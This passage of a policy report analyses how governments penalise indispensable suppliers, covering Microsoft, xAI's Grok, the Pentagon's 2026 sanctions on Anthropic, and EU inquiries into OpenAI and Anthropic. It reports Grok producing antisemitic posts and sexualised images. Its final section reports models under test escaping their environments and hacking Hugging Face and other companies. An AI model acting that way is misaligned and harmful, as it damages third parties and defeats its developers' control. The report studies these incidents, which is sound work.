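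The lighter penalty did not permanently reform KPMG. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some of its senior staff had obtained secret lists of the audits that the industry's regulator was about to inspect and improved the files before the inspectors came. The commission again chose a fine and outside supervision, which left the number of large audit firms at four.

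### Microsoft after the theft of officials' email

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that studied major hacks for the Department of Homeland Security, concluded in a report published in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticised the company for taking months to correct an inaccurate account of the theft.

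The State Department discovered the intrusion into Microsoft's product because it paid Microsoft extra for detailed logs, which many other customers did not have. Microsoft later gave these logs to more customers without charge.

Agencies could have bought email from Google, but much of the government also used Microsoft for documents, logins and security, and would have had to replace these or make them work with a rival's product. The board had no power to punish anyone, and no agency suspended Microsoft over the report. Brad Smith, the company's president, accepted responsibility before a House committee in June 2024, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

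The free security upgrade of 2021 had already made the government more reliant on Microsoft, and that reliance kept growing. Soon after the board's report, the Defense Department was planning to move more of its offices to Microsoft's most expensive licence. Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt objected that the department was rewarding Microsoft for its failures. In December FedRAMP approved GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts. The following month, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board.

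ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The American "digital escorts" who supervised them often lacked the skill to tell what the engineers were doing. Microsoft stopped the practice for Pentagon work. In late August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" and would require an outside audit. Within a week, the General Services Administration announced a new government-wide deal with the company, which included up to a year's free use of its Copilot AI assistant for many agencies.

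A letter and an audit belong near the bottom of an enforcement pyramid. This mild response does not prove that dependence protected Microsoft from harsher penalties, because the board had found poor security, not the breach of a particular contract term that a contracting officer would have needed to terminate a contract. However, the government could have declined to buy more from Microsoft without proving anything. The approval of GCC High is better evidence of dependence than the absence of a fine, because the reviewers gave existing use as a reason for approving it.

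### xAI's Grok

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions, which it reversed. Six days after the posts, the Pentagon announced that xAI would join Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in developing AI for national security, in deals worth up to $200 million each. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) describes the work as building AI workflows for key missions.

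GSA did react to the posts by dropping its plan to make Grok available to civilian agencies, according to *Wired*. The magazine also obtained a late August email in which a GSA official, on the White House's instructions, told staff to put xAI back on the government's purchasing schedule "ASAP". The 42-cent deal followed in September. So the agency penalized xAI, but its superiors reversed the penalty within about two months.

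Around the start of 2026, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. That month, Hegseth said that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks.

Grok joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform on 31 August. The platform is meant for more than three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The supplier is now Starshield AI, since xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February. Grok has clearance to handle sensitive unclassified information (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*), but that clearance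 covers data security, not whether the model will produce antisemitic text.

Dependence on Grok cannot explain this treatment. The Pentagon had offered Gemini on the same platform since December 2025 and added ChatGPT on the same day as Grok, so it could have left Grok out without interrupting anyone's work. The loss of service in the earlier condition for an enforcer was therefore close to zero for the Pentagon.

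The government may have been protecting its access to SpaceX's rockets, which the Pentagon relies on to launch many of its satellites. When Donald Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts during a quarrel in June 2025, officials reviewed them and concluded that most were too important to lose, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. A large company can therefore be hard to punish even if the offending product is easy to replace. But xAI and SpaceX were still separate companies in 2025, so this explains that year's events only if officials were worried about offending Musk himself.

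Officials also had a reason to want more vendors. One told Vincent that the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". The Pentagon had planned to put Claude on the platform too, but it excluded Anthropic in a dispute over the limits on military use. A buyer that has just lost one supplier may overlook a lot of bad behavior by another, even one it does not use yet. Keeping several vendors could therefore protect a badly behaved one, although it is supposed to make each of them easier to punish.

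Politics is at least as likely an explanation. Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, and Grok's makers advertised it as an alternative to the "woke" models the administration was criticising. If the White House did order GSA to reinstate the company, that looks more like favouritism than dependence on a chatbot. But it might not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires proof that the industry's own efforts caused the change.

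### Weak evidence and genuine reform

A supplier sometimes escapes punishment because officials cannot prove what it did, or because it has already fixed the problem. Leniency would be reasonable in either case, however much the government needed the supplier.

The best support for the first explanation comes from lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue companies that defraud the government. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) compared agencies' spending before and after such allegations. Agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with an accused firm while the case was open, but they cut it by about 15% after an investigation ended in a settlement. This pattern is consistent with agencies waiting for better evidence before acting.

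Still, a 15% cut is much less than exclusion. Because 15% is an average, every firm could have had a moderate cut, or firms that were easy to replace could have had a large cut and the others none. Only the second pattern would show that dependence mattered, and it is impossible to tell from the average which one occurred.

In these cases, stronger evidence did not bring heavier penalties. Andersen received the heaviest penalty, although its conviction was overturned on appeal, while KPMG admitted what it had done and stayed in business. The evidence against Boeing was strong enough for a suspension, but the Air Force still made exceptions to it. The evidence against Grok was in posts that anyone could read.

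In xAI's case, the government lacked a rule to enforce. The executive order on "woke" AI came two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, and OMB did not tell agencies how to put it into contracts until December. The sexualised images came from a consumer service that the government was not buying. A contracting officer would have struggled to find a term that xAI had broken. But GSA did not need a breach to leave Grok off its list, and it did so for a few weeks in the summer of 2025.

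Reform better explains when penalties end. Boeing changed its management, trained its staff and paid the Air Force's costs before its suspension ended. But reform does not explain the waiver for the spy satellite in the autumn of 2003. When Teets announced that award, he said that Boeing remained suspended and that he expected it to keep correcting its faults. The only reason he gave for the exception was that nobody else could launch the satellite. Dependence explains this decision more clearly than any other in these cases.

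Microsoft and xAI also promised to do better, and each was soon in trouble again. The reports about engineers in China came 13 months after Brad Smith's testimony, and the sexualised images appeared about six months after xAI's apology. Neither episode repeated the earlier fault exactly, so the companies may have fixed what they said they would. Even so, an official who relied on those promises as proof of present responsibility would have had good reason to reconsider.

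These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. When a contracting officer quietly drops a small software firm after a security failure, the press doesn't report it, so it is hard to check whether Microsoft was punished less than a replaceable company would have been. Karpoff and colleagues' study has a comparison group, so it is stronger evidence that important suppliers fare better, though it cannot show why.

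Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also found that when a firm came under suspicion, agencies replaced about 14% of its "cost-plus" contracts with fixed-price ones. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever the work costs and adds a fee, so a dishonest supplier can profit by inflating its costs. A fixed price removes that opportunity. The agencies could therefore protect themselves while continuing to buy from a supplier they did not trust, without waiting for a court to decide whether the allegations were true.

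## The United States government's sanctions against Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon set out to exclude Anthropic as a supplier, even though it was using the company's model in military operations, because Anthropic would not give up two restrictions that the Pentagon had tolerated for two years. An agency that distrusts a supplier can instead keep buying from it under stricter terms.

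### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the history, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement.

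In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all but those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request policy in a memo that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman notes that the memo also directed the department to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, which could cover a model's built-in refusals as well as its contract.

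Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, more than four months before the memo's deadline. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

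Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

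### What each side wanted

The Pentagon's main argument was about who makes decisions in a war. Commanders plan operations around their tools, and a supplier that reserves the right to rule out some lawful uses could disrupt those plans. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. A commander would understandably find that unacceptable. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

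The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet operate them reliably and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, such as combining records the government may lawfully hold into a profile of almost anyone. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

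If the law already forbade everything Anthropic was worried about, the company's restrictions would not have limited the Pentagon any further or protected anyone. The restrictions mattered only where Anthropic objected to a use that was legal or that government lawyers considered legal. Parnell's assurance did not settle such cases, because it described the Pentagon's intentions at the time, and the clause would have stayed in force after those intentions changed.

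### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store.

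OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department covers the same two subjects as Anthropic's restrictions, but it does so by citing existing law and department policy. Altman's amendments of 2 March added that, consistent with applicable laws, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic spying on Americans. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

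Tillipman sees two weaknesses in this wording. The limits could change if the government reinterprets those laws, and the word "intentionally" might exclude information about Americans that an analyst collects as a by-product of another task. Anthropic had wanted the contract to prohibit the uses even where the law allowed them.

OpenAI kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had. Besides running the cloud and the safety systems, it said that it would control access to its models and monitor their use. Anthropic could do none of this on the Pentagon's systems. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. Its two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. If the Pentagon's main fear was that a vendor would switch off a model during an operation,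 OpenAI's arrangement, as the company described it, was riskier. The Pentagon may have cared more about a vendor claiming the right to refuse some uses, or the full contract may give it protections that OpenAI has not published.

### The phase-out as a measure of dependence

The order to stop using Claude unintentionally tested how much each agency needed it. Many civilian agencies dropped it within days. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform the day of the order, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude and told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it seems to have decided before finding out what the effects would be.

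The military took about seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Progress of the Pentagon's withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth allow up to six months |
| Early March | Forces reportedly still use Claude in operations in Iran |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| 27 August | The six months run out |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% of the work on classified systems has moved |
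| Early October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The September figure comes from Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, and the October report is BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude in Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to analyse intelligence and, according to the Washington Post, to propose targets in Iran. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", whereas the BBC's October report presents the change as recent. Maven was the hardest use to interrupt, so if it moved by early summer, the Pentagon solved its worst problem quickly and the remaining delay was mostly routine.

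Seven months is a rough measure of how hard it is to switch vendors. The Pentagon had cabinet-level backing, several rival vendors and a strong desire to leave, so an ordinary agency might need longer. But officials were still negotiating with Anthropic in early March and may not have hurried at first, so the switch might have been possible in less time. The delay also does not measure how much service the military lost, since it kept using Claude while it installed the replacements.

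Michael said the transition had "been great", and that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had led the dispute, so he was not a neutral judge. But he also conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had quarrelled with the model's maker. He said the leading model changes so often that a buyer tied to one company may be left with a poor one.

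On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. News reports cited in Lin's order said that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. The ban had covered every Anthropic product, but officials made an exception for the one they could not replace, much as the Air Force did when it let Boeing launch a spy satellite while the company was suspended.

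### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made his designation under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from a 2010 law, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to a designation under that section go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Neither statute follows the ordinary debarment procedure, under which a contractor can respond to the charges.

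Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in the California case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

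On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly.

Several facts counted against the government:

- Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and raised its security clearances.
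- Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.
- Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the assessment meant to justify it. Michael's four-page memo is dated 2 March.
- The memo said the danger grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
- On 4 March, after designating the company a threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here."

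The government also changed its technical argument. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do so. By the summer, the government's lawyers were instead arguing that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version before installing it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

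Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that the court drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from Michael's memo, so the majority accepted a document that Lin found implausible.

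| Measure | What it banned | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal use of Anthropic's products | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under section 4713 | Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

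The broadest penalties failed in court, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems under a narrower one that survived. GSA again offers Claude to civilian agencies at a discount.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported the request. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.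 The petition was still pending then.

### The June export controls

In June the government took a different kind of action against Anthropic, ordering it to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was a limited version for general use, while only selected customers could use Mythos, which Anthropic considered risky because of its hacking abilities. The order came that Friday afternoon, and Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

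The order targeted foreigners, but the shutdown also cut off American customers. A company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses its software, which may be why Anthropic did not try to keep the models running for Americans.

Anthropic said that the order did not specify the government's national security concerns. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the matter a "misunderstanding". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Access began to return the next day,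 after the models had been offline for just under three weeks.

If Chow's account is right, this was a safety measure with a different purpose from the February ban. The government identified a fault, withdrew the product and allowed it back after a review. The withdrawal also caused little disruption, because the models had been out for three days and hardly anyone, inside or outside the government, could have built their work around them. By contrast, the Pentagon had used Claude for about two years before trying to remove it.

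The episode also shows how compulsion can back a voluntary scheme. The executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier let developers decline a pre-release government review, but after 12 June they knew the government might shut down a released model within hours. The government had named no standard, so a vendor that wanted to avoid Anthropic's experience could not tell how hard its safeguards had to be to bypass.

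### NSPM-11

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which turns part of the February ban into a general policy. It directs the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies.

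An agency head may grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires the relationship. Reasons include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days, and cannot delegate the task.

This makes the threat more credible than if each agency could choose whether to act. Termination is the default, and an official who wants to keep a needed vendor has to put that dependence on record and set an end date. But the memorandum does not specify whether an agency can grant a second waiver when the first expires. If it can, an agency could keep the vendor indefinitely without looking for a replacement.

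A bigger difficulty is that the policies don't make clear what a vendor must do to comply. They are mostly instructions to agencies, such as adopting AI quickly and choosing systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under the rule most relevant to vendors, no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If Lin's findings are right, Claude already met that requirement on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI's cloud arrangement, as the company described it in March, looks harder to reconcile with the rule, so an agency that applied it literally might have more questions for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

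The memorandum also blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gives agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they can bring in advanced models from several companies.

### Why dependence did not stop the penalty

The Pentagon sanctioned Anthropic even though it relied on Claude in active operations and had no replacement installed on the systems that mattered most. Heavy dependence therefore does not always protect a vendor, although under the theory set out earlier it should have made the Pentagon hesitate.

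The government's dependence on Claude still shaped the penalty. Civilian agencies that could manage without Claude stopped using it at once, while the Pentagon gave itself six months and then missed that deadline. The government also tried to keep Anthropic from leaving first, with Trump threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. This changes the earlier calculation, because a government that can compel a supplier to keep working need not lose the service when it announces the punishment. Anthropic would start losing customers immediately, while the Pentagon could spread its own disruption over the following months.

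As with any exclusion, the Pentagon could benefit only through other vendors or through Anthropic giving in. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that officials still hoped Anthropic would give in. Trump and Hegseth may also have valued the public fight for its own sake. They called Anthropic "woke" and accused it of "arrogance", which suggests that they wanted more than a change to one contract.

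The threat was exceptionally clear, but it did not change Anthropic's behaviour. In the compliance condition, p × q × S ≥ G, the chance of detection was 100%, because Anthropic refused in public. The company later estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If it had expected the measures to cost it $3 billion and thought there was a 50% chance that Hegseth would impose them, the expected cost of refusing would have been $1.5 billion, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth.

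Anthropic may have refused because it expected to win in court. If it saw an 80% chance that judges would block the penalty before it did much damage, the expected cost would drop to $300 million. Or it may have valued the restrictions more than money. Anthropic said that removing them would erode the purpose it was founded for, and its staff and customers might have left if it had given in. Claude's sudden popularity after the ban suggests that refusing also had some commercial benefits, since a penalty meant to shame a company can attract customers who admire what it did.

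The dispute also shows why credible penalties should not be treated as good in themselves. The formula is the same whether the government is punishing a company for skipping safety tests or for insisting on a safety restriction. People who think elected governments should decide how the military uses AI can reasonably see the Pentagon's position as a defence of democratic control. But even on that view, the penalty did not make Claude safer or enforce a rule about how it should behave. Anthropic also had much of the evidence that would support a claim of coercion, since it had kept to restrictions its customer had long accepted, and the government threatened it only after the argument became public.

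The president ordered a permanent ban on Anthropic across the whole government after the company refused to change a contract. This penalty was much harsher than the one for xAI, which was off a civilian purchasing list for a few weeks because of Grok's antisemitic posts.

### What other vendors could learn

Lin wrote that a public example, "by definition, operates by deterring third-party behavior". She presumed that the audience was other AI companies and defence contractors. The government was attempting what the deterrence studies call general deterrence. The paper-mill results suggest that a visible penalty can have a large effect on firms that were not penalised themselves.

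It is hard to tell whether the sanctions deterred other vendors from insisting on restrictions like Anthropic's. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil in August, and by then the Pentagon was demanding lawful-use terms from every AI supplier. But Hegseth had said in February that the other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns, and companies with no plans to insist on such restrictions did not need to be deterred. Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would offer the government whatever it wanted. Competition for the contract could have produced the same result without any punishment.

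There is better evidence that the penalty frightened contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the penalty would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. The former officials who supported a rehearing said the D.C. Circuit's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). All of these groups argued for Anthropic's side, so they had reason to stress the harm, and none reported a particular company that had dropped a safety measure.

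A vendor that studied the case might express its limits by reference to existing law, as OpenAI did, or build them into its own systems instead of its contract. It might object in private, since Lin found that publicity turned a negotiation into a punishment. It might be readier to sue, because Anthropic won a court order within a month and kept most of its business. None of these lessons would lead a vendor to test its models more thoroughly or report its incidents sooner. The case could even reassure a company that hid a failed safety test, because the AI vendor that the government has penalized most heavily had stated its objections openly.

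## The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission spent the autumn of 2026 considering whether to act against OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both lost control of models during testing. These incidents were much closer to ordinary safety failures than the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over a contract clause was. The Commission had only just gained the power to punish such failures, and it wanted both companies' models to help defend European networks.

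In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. In each case, models under test had reached the internet. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission therefore did not have to detect the break-ins itself, but the companies still held most of the evidence about their causes.

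### The Commission's powers, article by article

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three of its powers as designed to escalate. Before using any of them, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for misleading answers.

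If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to match what the provider gives its own employees. It also lets the Commission make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, whereas OpenAI's embedded assessors have no comparable powers.

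The Commission may have difficulty finding the experts. The regulation requires it to consider whether a candidate had a contract with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier models partly because they work with the developers, so the best-qualified evaluators may also have the most ties to providers.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

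The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out fines for a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, ignores an information request, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a required measure.

| Power | Use against OpenAI and Anthropic by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks with the company | Under way since July |
| Information requests (Article 91) | Sent to both; the Commission is assessing the replies |
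| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | None reported |
| Required measures, up to withdrawal (Article 93) | None reported |
| Fines (Article 101) | None; proceedings that could lead to them may open in December or January |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can fine a company for a misleading answer without evaluating a model. It can also keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law.

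Withdrawing the model would cut off every European customer, while a fine can hurt a large vendor without interrupting anyone's service. No step in the US Energy Department's contract clause is sure to do both.

### How much 3% could be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, and each further €1 billion of turnover adds €30 million to the maximum. Christoph estimates the maximum for a company like Alphabet, Google's owner, at more than €9 billion. Anthropic has said that the Pentagon's measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, so the 3% would determine its maximum for that year.

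| Worldwide turnover in the preceding year | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| €500 million | €15 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion |

For a fast-growing company, the date of the decision matters. Suppose a vendor's turnover rises from €5 billion in 2025 to €20 billion in 2026. If the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, the Commission could fine the vendor at most €150 million in December 2026, but up to €600 million a month later. A slow procedure can therefore increase the maximum fine, although it also gives the vendor more time to argue its case.

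Whether such a fine deters a vendor depends on how much the violation saved. The vendor in the earlier example saved $50 million by skipping tests and expected a 40% chance of a fine. A fine would have to reach $125 million to deter it, the maximum for a company with turnover of about $4.2 billion. For a larger company, a fine below the maximum could be enough.

Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company has made. It does not mention voluntary disclosure, but the Commission could still give OpenAI and Anthropic credit for it on grounds of proportionality. If the Commission does not, the next vendor with an escaped model will have less reason to report it.

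### From voluntary documents to formal requests

On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". It sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler had found the AI Office's approach before August "very cooperative".

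It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received these first requests. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) ("When unreleased AI models come into the law's view") lists both companies and Google among more than 30 recipients, but the Commission has not published the names. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already held close discussions with them.

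The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

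The Commission also sought technical advice. Its *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October at which the panel of outside experts discussed loss-of-control incidents. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. The proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they affected any EU-based organisation.

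If the Commission opened proceedings, it would still have to send the company its preliminary findings, show it the evidence and give it at least 21 days to respond before it could impose a fine. The company could then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court could also increase it. The Commission has little legal reason to hurry, because it has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

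### Does the law cover a model under test?

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply to what happened. Huxiu's article, by the legal writer Zhang Ying, bases this argument on three definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions suggest that the duties to test models, secure them and report serious incidents begin only with release. If so, a model could break out of a laboratory before release and cause the harm the Act is meant to prevent, and its developer would not have broken the Act.

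The European Commission's guidance likewise says that the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market. But OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models there, so they are certainly providers of those models. The dispute is about whether their duties extend to a model that was still in testing.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the violation would be the company's poor precautions, not the break-in. The argument fits the Act's purpose, since the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. It would be easier to make about a model the company later released than about one it never meant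 to sell, because the company should have used what it learned in testing to assess the released model's risks.

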